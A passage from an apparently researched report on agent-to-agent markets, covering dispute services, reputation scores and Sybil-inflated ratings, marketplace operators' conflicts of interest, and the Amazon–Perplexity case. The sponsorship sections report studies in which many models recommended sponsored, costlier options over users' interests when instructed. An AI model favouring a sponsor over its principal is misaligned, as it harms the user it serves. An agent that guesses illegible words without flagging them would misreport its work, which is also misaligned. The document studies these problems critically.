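In *RAILS* (June 2026), De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose a neutral service that decides whether an agent did what it agreed to do. They work for Evolutionairy AI, which is developing the service.

The parties first sign an *obligation*, a structured document that states the task, the tests for success and the evidence required. If the broker's agent hires the translation agent, the two sign a new obligation, and the service judges each obligation separately. An investigator with access to both signed obligations could find the link in the chain where "no reuse" became "confidential".

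RAILS ranks evidence by where it comes from. An agent's unsigned claim is the weakest, followed by its signed claim. A witness's signature and a receipt from a system with no interest in the outcome both rank higher, but RAILS doesn't rank them against each other. Attestation from trusted hardware is stronger, and mathematical proof is the strongest. The parties choose a minimum, and no significant payment may rest on anything weaker. An opinion counts only as much as the weakest evidence behind it, so if a reviewer relied partly on the translation agent's own claims, its opinion drops to the bottom rank. However, the definition of a witness doesn't seem to exclude one that depends on the broker for work, so the review firm's signature might still rank above the translation firm's.

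De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the idea on 180 invented cases, mostly to see how AI models perform as the only judge. Nine models read agents' reports of completed work and decided whether to release payment. When defective work was supported only by the agent's own assurance, individual models approved between 0% and 96.7% of it. The four that approved none of it approved at most half of the legitimate work. In matched pairs of reports that differed only in a hidden fact about whether the work was sound, no model approved the honest report more often than the dishonest one. A better model couldn't have either, because the text contained no clue to the hidden fact. This is good evidence against releasing Ana's money based on a pass box.

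The evidence for RAILS itself is weaker. It approved none of the defective work, but only because its rules reject unsupported assurances, and honest agents with no better evidence get the same refusal. It also did not break its rule on minimum evidence in about 1.23 million simulated attacks, which the paper describes as confirming that the software follows its specification. When the only sign of a defect was an informal note, RAILS refused to settle the case, whereas some of the models read the note and caught the problem.

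RAILS also checks work against the written obligation, not against what the person wanted. In one of De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's examples, a user needs a 100-watt laptop charger and the agent orders a 65-watt one. RAILS catches the error if the obligation says 100 watts, but if the agent wrote 65 into the obligation by mistake, the order passes every check. They also leave open how to assign fault when one agent hires another that hires a third, as in Ana's case.

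### What has been built

Most of these designs have never handled a real dispute. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework rather than a working system, and Baxi's design is theoretical. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked proofs, but report no commercial use. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran their system on a public test network, where the money isn't real. In their experiments, an ordinary escrow company would have paid out exactly as much, so the blockchain matters only if the customer doesn't trust whoever holds the money.

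According to de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, two parts of RAILS are in use: a reliability score for each output and the decision on whether an agent met its obligation. They give no results from real transactions, and the rules on collateral and penalties exist only as a specification. The closest existing practice they identify is in the Virtuals network, a blockchain marketplace for agents, where an evaluator must assess the work before escrow releases the payment. This evaluator is another market participant that earns a fee, so a customer like Ana would still have to ask who chose it.

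## Whether reputation scores reflect what the person got

Checking every job from scratch costs money, so buyers also rely on earlier customers' experience. In an agent market, they can look up a *reputation score*, a published summary of past feedback on an agent. Ana's assistant has never dealt with the broker, but thousands of other assistants may have.

### How a score disciplines a seller

A translation firm that cheats today risks a bad rating, which costs it business later. Honest work pays if

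gain from cheating now < chance of a bad rating × future profit lost because of it.

Suppose again that skipping the final human review saves the firm €50. The firm earns a profit of €30 per job, and a bad rating drives away ten future jobs, so each bad rating costs the firm €300. If skipping the review always led to a bad rating, the firm would do the review. If it led to one only 5% of the time, the firm would lose €15 on average and would skip the review. The firm breaks even when the chance of a bad rating is one in six.

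Future profit can deter a firm from cheating, as a deposited bond would, but only if the profit is large enough. If translation firms compete so hard that each earns only €3 per job, ten lost jobs cost €30, and even certain detection wouldn't deter them. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that buyers who can't check quality in advance have to pay somewhat more than the work costs, so that sellers have something to lose. Competition that gets Ana a lower price can therefore make reputation less effective. A firm that plans to close next month also has little future profit to lose.

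### Who gives the rating

Ana has never heard of the translation firm, so the broker's agent rates it instead. The broker cares whether the pages arrived by Thursday noon and passed the review. Ana's assistant rates the broker, probably on Friday when the file arrives, three days before a doctor opens it.

Suppose a translation firm does 1,000 jobs. It delivers 980 on time and gets bad ratings for the 20 late ones. Of the 980, 200 contain an error that somebody finds weeks later. Such an error lowers the firm's score only if somebody traces it to the translation, finds out which firm did the work and has the right to rate that firm. If this happens for 5% of the errors, the firm gets ten more bad ratings. Its score is then 97%, but only 78% of its clients got a good translation on time.

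Such scores can also rank firms in the wrong order.

| Firm | Late jobs | Jobs with errors found later | Score | Clients who got good work on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual, careless | 20 | 200 | 97% | 78% |
| Punctual, very careless | 20 | 400 | 96% | 58% |
| Careful, sometimes late | 50 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

An assistant that picks the firm with the highest score hires the careless firm and ranks the careful one last. Two hundred more errors lower a firm's score by one point, while thirty more late jobs lower it by three. A firm that wants a better score therefore gains more by working faster than by checking its work more carefully.

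Asking Ana directly wouldn't fix everything, since people can fail to notice a poor deal, as the participants in Project Deal apparently did.

### Ratings in human markets

Human markets have similar problems even without hidden subcontractors. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied eBay, where the average seller had more than 99% positive feedback and the median seller had 100%. Many unhappy buyers had left no rating, so Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by its total number of sales, which counted silence against the seller. By this measure, the typical seller scored about two thirds, and people who had bought from low-scoring sellers were less likely to return to eBay. In an experiment, eBay moved higher-scoring sellers up in some buyers' search results, and those buyers came back more often.

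Software can rate every job automatically, which would end the silence. It wouldn't help with errors that appear after the rating.

Ratings also tend to rise over time. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where the average rating rose from under four stars out of five in 2007 to more than 4.8 in 2016. They attribute much of the rise to lower standards rather than better work. Clients didn't want to harm the people they had hired, and as the average rose, any rating below five stars became more damaging. Clients were more critical in private ratings, but those began to rise too once the platform used them in a public score.

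An assistant can rate a translation agent without feeling sorry for it, but a broker has a reason to rate a regular supplier generously, because a bad rating would suggest that the broker's customers had received bad work.

Sellers can also buy ratings. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in Facebook groups. Ratings rose while the sellers bought reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products, which suggests that the bought reviews had mostly promoted poor products. These sellers had to find real people and pay for their purchases, but an agent's owner can invent the reviewers.

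### Quality that the buyer never learns

A *credence good* is a product or service whose quality the buyer may never learn. Buyers can judge a chair before they buy it and a restaurant after they have eaten there, but a car repair customer can tell only that the car runs, not whether it needed the new part. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and car repair is a standard example.

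Ana's job is partly a credence good. She knows on Friday whether the file has arrived, and an official may reject a certificate with a misspelled name. But she can't tell whether the translator deciphered a hard-to-read word or guessed it. If a doctor relies on the guess and her mother gets worse, everyone may blame the illness. Ana may also never find out if someone reuses the records. When the chance that cheating leads to a bad rating is close to zero, the prospect of future business can't deter it, however valuable that business is.

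In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), Henry Schneider tested whether the prospect of future business improves the quality of a credence good. He took a car with known faults to garages, posing either as a possible regular customer or as someone about to move away. Garages often missed real faults and recommended unnecessary repairs, and the prospect of repeat business made little difference to the quality of their advice.

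Agents may even get lower ratings for being honest. A translation agent that marks sixty words as illegible seems worse than one that guesses them all, at least to a client who can't read the originals.

### Scores in a public registry

The most detailed evidence on agents' scores comes from a study of ERC-8004, the standard behind the blockchain registry in which few agents were usable. Xiong and colleagues examined it on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Coinbase's Base, from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Anyone with a wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account, can rate an agent without having hired it, except the agent's registered owner or operator.

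An owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet. *Sybil identities* are multiple identities that one party controls and presents as independent. A new wallet needs some currency for transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, including across blockchains. They ignored sources that were programs rather than ordinary accounts, since many unrelated people may use the same program.

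| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

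Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since a company might fund wallets for its real customers. Xiong and colleagues call the groups only candidates for coordinated campaigns, but some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, they traced 80 wallets to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote nearly three quarters of all the ratings. The 76 reviewers can't represent the customers of 4,310 rated agents, even if all of them were honest.

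Among agents that kept some ratings after the removal, the median change in score was a drop of 11 points on Ethereum, a rise of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and almost zero on Base.

Altering a score is cheap because the registry's own summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker can submit a single rating of

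(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 wouldn't prevent inflation, since a single rating of 100 would still raise the median agent's score above 90. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times as much.

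The scores don't all measure the same thing. Some reviewers enter an agent's revenue in dollars, and ratings labelled "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one, so a 4 can mean excellent or terrible. Xiong and colleagues also compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The two sets showed no significant correlation, though they should roughly agree if both measured how good an agent is.

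Few ratings can be traced to any work. Between 98.7% and 100%, depending on the blockchain, had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses, although they may have paid another way.

### What the designers intended

In their first draft of *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) already expected specialised services to do the scoring outside the blockchain, and the designers never presented the raw average as a trust signal. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and expects others to build reputation systems for reviewers. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and revised their paper after hearing from the proposers, but they object that these reputation systems don't exist yet and that any service built on the registry starts from the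 same ratings.

That seems a fair criticism of relying on the registry today, though not of publishing the ratings. An assistant that needs a broker now can use the raw ratings or trust a private service that calculates its own scores, such as Helixa, which scores agents on Base.

The standard also calls for stronger checks when more is at stake, and gives ordering pizza and medical diagnosis as the two extremes. Ana's records are closer to medical diagnosis. The stronger checks belong in a separate validation registry, but Xiong and colleagues found no such registry operating on the main networks.

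In the later draft, an agent had to authorise a client before that client could rate it, and scores had to be between 0 and 100. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied had neither rule. Under the draft, the translation agent would have authorised the broker that hired it, but not Ana, so she couldn't have rated it. Under the contracts in use, Ana can rate the translation firm if she discovers its name, but someone can also submit ratings from any number of invented customers.

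### Cheap new names and old names with new agents

A seller with a bad record can also start over under a new identity, a problem Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If a new identity is free, a bad rating can hurt a seller only to the extent that newcomers do worse than sellers with a good record. Buyers therefore have to treat newcomers with suspicion, and honest newcomers have to accept poor terms at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no other arrangement produces much more cooperation.

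For the translation firm, the dues have to exceed €50 divided by the chance of a bad rating, the same formula as for a bond. With a 5% chance, a new firm would have to give up €1,000 before customers could trust it, which favours large, established firms. Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. An entry fee lets buyers trust newcomers but keeps out sellers who can't afford it. A system could also give each person one free identity that they can't replace, but someone would have to make sure nobody gets two.

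*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities on several blockchains. Penalties would stay with the agent's main identity even after its owner removed the link to the blockchain where the agent incurred them. This would make the penalties harder to escape, but the owner could still abandon the main identity too and register a new one.

An agent can also keep its good reputation after the service behind it changes. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can edit the file that tells customers where to reach the agent. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer who wrote an earlier token standard objected that a rated agent may not produce the same results once someone else buys it. A good record would be worth a lot to a buyer who plans to cheat.

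The same problem arises without a sale if the firm switches to a cheaper model. Suppose an agent did 970 of its first 1,000 jobs well, then changed models and failed half of the next 50. Its score would fall only from 97% to 94.8%, although a new customer would have a 50% chance of getting bad work. A score based on the last 50 jobs would show the change, but it would contain less information about rare, serious mistakes and would be easier to flood with fake ratings. Trusted hardware could prove which model is running, which would let a marketplace start a new record after each change. But the owner would have to agree to this, and it wouldn't detect other changes that affect quality, such as a human reviewer leaving the firm.

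### Improving the ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only from reviewers who can point to a verifiable payment or task. Declaring a payment isn't enough, because nobody checks the declaration. On Base, flagged reviewers gave 92.6% of the ratings that declared a payment, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Checking the declarations would be difficult at present, since 668 of the 669 payment codes that reviewers supplied there led to one shared escrow account rather than to a particular agent.

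Requiring a verified payment would make fake ratings more expensive but wouldn't prevent them. An owner can hire its own agent through a second wallet, pay €500 and get the money back. If the marketplace takes a 5% fee, the rating costs €25, which may still be worthwhile for a firm that wants its first good reviews. Tying ratings to payment would also stop Ana from rating the translation firm, because the broker paid the firm. For a chain, the rule would have to accept ratings from customers further up if there is proof that the firm worked on their job.

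Delayed ratings by the person herself would address the missing errors more directly. Ana's assistant could ask her again a month after the clinic visit. If such questions raised the share of errors that reach the score from 5% to 60%, the careless firm's score would fall from 97% to 86%. But Ana may not answer, or may not know whether there was an error. She may also blame the broker for a mistake by the translation firm, so the broker would have to pass her rating on, with records of who did what. A firm could also change its model within that month, so her rating might describe a model it no longer uses.

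Credence goods also need an expert to check them. If a marketplace paid a second translator to recheck a random 50 of the firm's 1,000 jobs, the translator would find errors in about ten, and the firm couldn't prevent this by pleasing the broker.

Another option is to give some reviewers more weight than others. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median instead of the average and limiting each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also suggest grouping wallets with the same source of funds and capping each group's influence. These changes would stop the crudest attacks, though a careful attacker can fund each wallet from a different source. The changes also wouldn't affect what honest reviewers know. If the most trusted reviewers are large brokers, giving them more weight makes the score a better guide to what brokers want.

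### Limiting the sum at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) assumes that fake ratings will continue and tries to limit how much money they can attract. In this system, each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to other agents. A payment goes through only if links of trust with enough unused capacity connect the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents.

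Suppose honest agents have only two trust links to a fraudster's group, worth €10 each. The fraudster can create 10,000 identities that trust one another with €1,000 each, but every route from an honest buyer still crosses one of the two €10 links. Honest agents can therefore have at most €20 at risk with the whole group at any moment.

A payment ties up capacity along its route until the buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment. Neutral feedback frees the capacity without adding a link, and negative feedback destroys the capacity. A new seller can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's value, much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick described.

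In simulations, the amount at risk stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. A rule that counted positive ratings authorised 10,000 times as much. The prototype ran only on a local test blockchain, where approving a typical payment would have cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at current prices.

Zhang and colleagues also built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each. The network couldn't carry 44 of them by any route. Almost all payments went through in a larger, denser artificial network, so the system may become more useful as the market grows. For now, Ana's assistant would probably struggle to send €850 to a broker it had never used.

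Zhang and colleagues point out that the limit covers losses at a single moment, not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a problem before the feedback deadline, the system frees the capacity and the seller can do the same thing again. They suggest different deadlines for different services.

This weakness matters a lot for Ana's job, where errors appear weeks later. Her assistant may give positive feedback on Friday because the file arrived on time, which would add €850 of trust in the broker before anyone has used the translation. The limit covers only payments, so it wouldn't reduce the €20,000 loss if someone sold her mother's records.

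### Whether anyone has compared scores with outcomes

No published study seems to have compared agents' scores with what the person who made the original request got. Xiong and colleagues leave effects on users to future research and note that agents do their work outside the blockchain, where outsiders mostly can't observe it. Zhang and colleagues measure money at risk rather than the quality of the work.

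Nosko and Tadelis could use eBay's records to see whether buyers came back, but researchers studying a chain of agents would need to know how each job turned out months later and which agents had worked on it. A company that runs an assistant or a marketplace could collect both, but it also controls which scores customers see. Independent researchers could start smaller by buying a few hundred translations from agents with different scores and paying experts to check them.

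## Marketplace and platform operators as a further principal

Ana's assistant finds the broker in a marketplace, where the operator decides which brokers the assistant sees. The operator usually earns its money from the sellers, so it has its own reasons to prefer one broker to another, even though it does no translating and is not part of the delegation chain.

### What an operator decides

Suppose sixty translation brokers want Ana's job. The operator makes at least six decisions that affect what she gets.

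| Decision | What happens to Ana's request | Why the operator may decide against her interest |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sell | Forty of the sixty brokers get a listing | A weak broker still pays fees, and a good one may compete with the operator's own service |
| How to rank results | Her assistant receives ten brokers in a fixed order | Some brokers pay more than others |
| Which fees to charge | The broker gives up a share of the €850 | The broker recovers the fee through its price or by hiring cheaper firms |
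| What data to keep | The operator records that her assistant refused €880 and accepted €850 | Brokers would pay to know what customers like Ana accept |
| Who wins disputes | The operator decides whether she gets a refund | The broker brings it thousands of jobs, while Ana brings one |
| Which outside agents may enter | It can turn her assistant away | People see advertisements, and it may have its own assistant to promote |

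An operator that is also a seller has the clearest conflict of interest. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) cites an allegation that Apple changed its App Store ranking so that a search for music apps put Apple Music first and Spotify 23rd. It also points out that shops that take a percentage of each sale profit more when customers buy the more expensive version of a product. With a 15% fee, an operator earns €127.50 on an €850 translation and €105 on a €700 one.

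### One agent, several principals

Economists call it *common agency* when one agent's choice affects several principals, who each try to influence it. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) calls it delegated if the principals choose to leave a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through one broker, and intrinsic if the agent has the decision to make anyway, like a firm that two governments tax and regulate. A marketplace is closer to the delegated kind, since brokers and customers both choose to use it.

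In their model, each principal separately offers the agent a payment that depends on the outcome, and the agent cares only about the total. Suppose two brokers both quote €850 for Ana's job. One scores 9 out of 10 for quality and pays the operator a commission of 5%, or €42.50. The other scores 7 and pays 15%, or €127.50, so the operator earns €85 more if the worse broker gets the job. If the better translation is worth an extra €100 to Ana, she could promise the operator €90 for sending her to the better broker, and she and the operator would both gain.

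Ana never makes this offer. The marketplace charges her nothing, or a fee that stays the same whichever broker comes first, and she may never learn which translation would have been better. Bernheim and Whinston show that when every principal makes an offer and observes the outcome, the principals together pay no more than necessary for what the agent does. The agent's action can still be a poor choice for them as a group if hidden information would have left them worse off even if they had cooperated. Ana is worse off than any principal in the model because only the brokers' payments change with the ranking.

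### How much weight puts the worse broker first

Operators rarely rank by commission alone. Suppose this one gives each broker a score of

(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × commission,

where *w* is the weight on commission, between 0 and 1, and commission is in percentage points. The better broker scores 9 − 4*w* and the worse one 7 + 8*w*. The worse broker therefore comes first if *w* is above one sixth, or about 17%. An operator that gives quality 80% of the weight can truthfully say that it ranks mainly by quality, and it will still put the worse broker first.

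The 17% depends on the units, so it means little by itself. The worse broker scores two points lower on quality, but its commission is ten percentage points higher. It ranks first whenever the operator values a point of quality at less than five percentage points of commission, which is €42.50 on this job.

A high commission can also lower the quality of the work. The broker in Ana's chain keeps €200 after it has paid the translation and review firms. A 15% commission would take €127.50 of that and give the broker a stronger reason to look for cheaper firms.

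Repeat business gives the operator a reason to favour the better broker. If customers return for another job 90% of the time after using the better broker and 70% of the time after using the worse one, they place an average of 10 jobs with the better broker or 3.3 with the worse one, and the operator earns an average of €425 per customer from either. But if customers can't judge a translation and return 80% of the time regardless, the operator earns €212.50 per customer from the better broker and €637.50 from the worse one. Ana needs only one set of records translated and can't judge the result, so the operator risks very little by sending her to the worse broker.

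### Why inaccurate search can pay

An intermediary may gain from making search less accurate even if every store sells something worthwhile. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models an intermediary that knows which of two stores each customer would prefer and earns money from every visit. It can send every customer to their preferred store first, or send some to the other store first. Those customers still go on to the store they wanted, so they make two visits instead of one, but some customers expect this and stay away.

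Suppose 100 customers each value a visit to store A at €80 and a visit to store B at €20. Each visit also takes time and effort, which the customers value at amounts spread evenly from €0 to €100.

| | Customers who come | Visits to A | Visits to B | Income if both stores pay €1 a visit | Income if A pays €1 and B pays €3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to A first | 80 | 80 | 20 | €100 | €140 |
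| Half go to B first | 60 | 60 | 40 | €100 | €180 |

With accurate search, the 80 customers whose cost is below €80 come, and 20 of them find B worth a visit too. With inaccurate search, a customer looking for A expects one and a half visits worth €90 in total, so she comes only if a visit costs her less than €60. The intermediary loses a quarter of its customers but still earns more if B pays three times as much per visit as A. With evenly spread costs like these, the intermediary gains from diverting customers exactly when the stores they like less pay it more. Hagiu and Jullien think this is common in practice, since popular stores can bargain for low fees. In the published version, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), they also show that an intermediary can use diversion to influence the stores' prices. This can lower prices, so customers don't always lose overall.

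AI assistants could make diversion pointless, because software can contact a broker with almost no effort, and a customer who can search that easily visits every store, whatever order they appear in. But the assistants in *Magentic Marketplace* mostly took the first proposal they received. An assistant that does this never reaches the better broker, which is worse for Ana than the extra visit in the model.

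Competition between marketplaces doesn't always help either. Hagiu and Jullien discuss two extreme cases. If stores sell through every platform and each customer uses only one, the platforms compete for customers and make search accurate. If each store uses one platform and customers check them all, the platforms compete for stores, and search may become less accurate than under a monopoly. An assistant that searches every marketplace is therefore good for Ana today, but if all assistants did so and brokers signed exclusive deals, operators would have more reason to please the brokers. Charging customers for access seems a more dependable limit on diversion, because Hagiu and Jullien find in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition* that platforms which do so have less incentive to divert customers.

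### How agents react to positions and labels

Disclosure limits diversion only if the customer's agent discounts paid results. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock online shop. Three models each made almost 4,000 choices among eight similar products, such as staplers or washing machines. Positions, prices, ratings and labels varied at random, so differences in the models' choices show the effect of each. The table shows these effects for a product that a model would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

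| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of purchase with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance of purchase with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that "Overall Pick" would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, but sponsorship also buys a better position. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Similar biases appeared when the models received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page. Telling them to ignore position didn't help much, but telling them to put price first weakened the effect of "Overall Pick", so an assistant that knows its principal's priorities may be harder to steer.

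The operator awards the "Overall Pick" label and could give it to brokers that pay high commissions, without marking it as an advertisement. The label would be worth far more to those brokers than a sponsored slot. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones chose more sensibly among hotels in Kireyev's test. But an update can also create a new bias, as when one changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference from the bottom row to the top.

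Paid content also reaches agents through the tools they use. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertisements in the results of public MCP servers in November 2026. Of 101,363 addresses that answered, only 579 showed any evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and almost two thirds of the links hid where they led. On about half of the 226 servers, the operator had inserted the ads itself, mostly as links that earn it a commission. Queries that expressed an intent to buy returned substantially different ads from other queries on the same subject, but disclosure did not change. The true amount of advertising is probably higher, since nearly 160,000 more addresses required a login.

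Ad disclosure rules depend on a person seeing the label. Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires each ad to be identified as an ad and to show who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. The US Federal Trade Commission requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that an ad in a tool result goes to the model first, and the model may drop the label when it writes its answer. They propose a separate data field for each ad, which the user's software would display whatever the model wrote. This would help Ana only if the server operators filled in the field honestly.

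### The assistant's provider

The company that supplies Ana's assistant is also an operator, and its interests give the most reason to doubt that the assistant is loyal to her. If Ana pays little or nothing for the assistant, the provider has to earn its money from someone else. It could show advertisements, take a referral fee for each job, or have the assistant ask only preferred partners for quotes. Ana would find the last of these hardest to notice, because an honest comparison of three partner brokers looks like a comparison of the whole market.

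*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a provider that chooses the answer quality, amount of advertising and price of each of its plans. A more capable model helps users more, but it also makes the advertising more valuable. Ads don't have to distort the answers. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one published audit of ads in deployed chatbots, which found that ChatGPT kept ads separate from its generated text and placed them below it. This works when a person reads the page, but there may be no page to show an ad on when an assistant places the order.

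Models can put a sponsor ahead of the user when their instructions favour the sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts of interest. In one of its tests, as summarised by the marketing firm Goodie, 23 models could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Given an instruction that mildly favoured the sponsor, 18 of them recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The differences suggest that training matters and that a provider could make a model resist such instructions.

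Users can defend themselves easily, at least for now. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier set of experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request of about thirty tokens, or a sentence or two, removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Ana could ask her assistant for a table of brokers with prices and qualifications, but she would have to know to ask, and the table would include only brokers the assistant had looked up.

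Recommendations can be biased even without commissions. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a company that recommends its own product to individual customers and shows that, under some conditions, the company profits from recommendations that lower overall welfare. A provider that opened its own translation service would be in a similar position.

The same provider may supply the broker's agent. It could then hold both Ana's limit of €900 and the broker's minimum of €650, in two customers' records that it has promised to keep apart. Even if it never looks at those records, it can profit from the customers' rivalry by selling each an upgrade to a stronger model. Agency law generally lets one agent act for both sides of a deal only if both give informed consent. That rule may not apply here, because a provider that merely supplies software to two customers may not legally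 be an agent of either.

### Duties of loyalty

Under disclosure rules, Ana would learn that the assistant's provider takes a commission. A duty of loyalty would forbid the provider from letting the commission affect its recommendation. American regulators have applied similar ideas to older software. The Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2017 that automated investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, as human advisers do. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a comparison tool for financial products can break the law by steering people towards products that pay its operator more, but it withdrew this guidance the following year. Neither position covers a translation. Senator Warner's bill would cover AI agents in general, but it hasn't become law.

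Proving a breach would be easier than with a human adviser. An investigator could send an assistant the same request hundreds of times, change only which broker pays the commission, and see whether the recommendation changes. Allouah and colleagues tested the effect of labels in much the same way. The investigator would need the provider's cooperation to change the commissions, or would have to reproduce its instructions outside the live service.

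A serious objection to a strict duty is that advertising can fund assistants for people who couldn't otherwise afford one, and an assistant that sometimes favours a sponsor may still get them a better deal than they would find alone. A rule could allow ads next to the answer and ban payments that change it. For tasks like Ana's, where the assistant chooses and pays by itself, this rule would effectively ban commissions unless the provider passed them on to her.

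### Amazon and Perplexity

Even a loyal assistant is no use to Ana if the marketplace won't let it in. The leading case concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that, before Comet's release, Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law.

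Amazon argued that Perplexity entered customers' accounts covertly, broke the store's terms and created security risks. It also complained of a worse shopping experience and weaker privacy, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real concern was advertising income, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs", as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Perplexity also argued in its appeal that Amazon had shown no harm after eight months and that the account holders had authorised the access, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity’s agents can still shop on Amazon’s marketplaces* (2026).

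Both sides' explanations can be true. An operator has trouble running fraud checks on an agent it can't recognise, and an operator that sells advertising loses money when software does the shopping.

On 9 March 2026, the district court barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that it entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity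 Ban*, 2026).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That decision settles only the temporary ban. The lawsuit goes back to the district court, where Amazon can still argue its case.

The ruling gives Ana limited help. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*, the judges confined it to the facts of the case and set no broader principles for AI agents. The ruling concerns hacking laws, so a marketplace can still ban agents in its terms and close the accounts of customers who use them. The reasoning also depends on a person directing the assistant. If Ana's assistant gave her login to the broker's agent, a court would have to decide whether she or the broker was using the account.

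### What operators do for the people who use them

Operators have a good argument that people like Ana need them. Suppose one unscreened broker in twenty would take her €850 and disappear. Her average loss would be €42.50, the same as a 5% commission. If it costs €400 to check a broker's identity, insurance and past work, she can't afford to do it for one job, but an operator can spread the cost over 1,000 jobs at 40 cents each.

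An operator can also hold the money until the work arrives, refund Ana, and recover the sum from the broker's later earnings. She is unlikely to sue a company in another country over €850. Because the operator sees every job, it may also notice that thirty customers have complained about the same translation firm, which no single customer could. The blockchain registry that Xiong and colleagues studied has no operator to do these things, whereas eBay could move its better sellers up in the search results.

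All of this requires the power to exclude sellers and agents, which an operator can also use against its competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart. There is little public evidence on how often agent marketplaces reject sellers or pay refunds.

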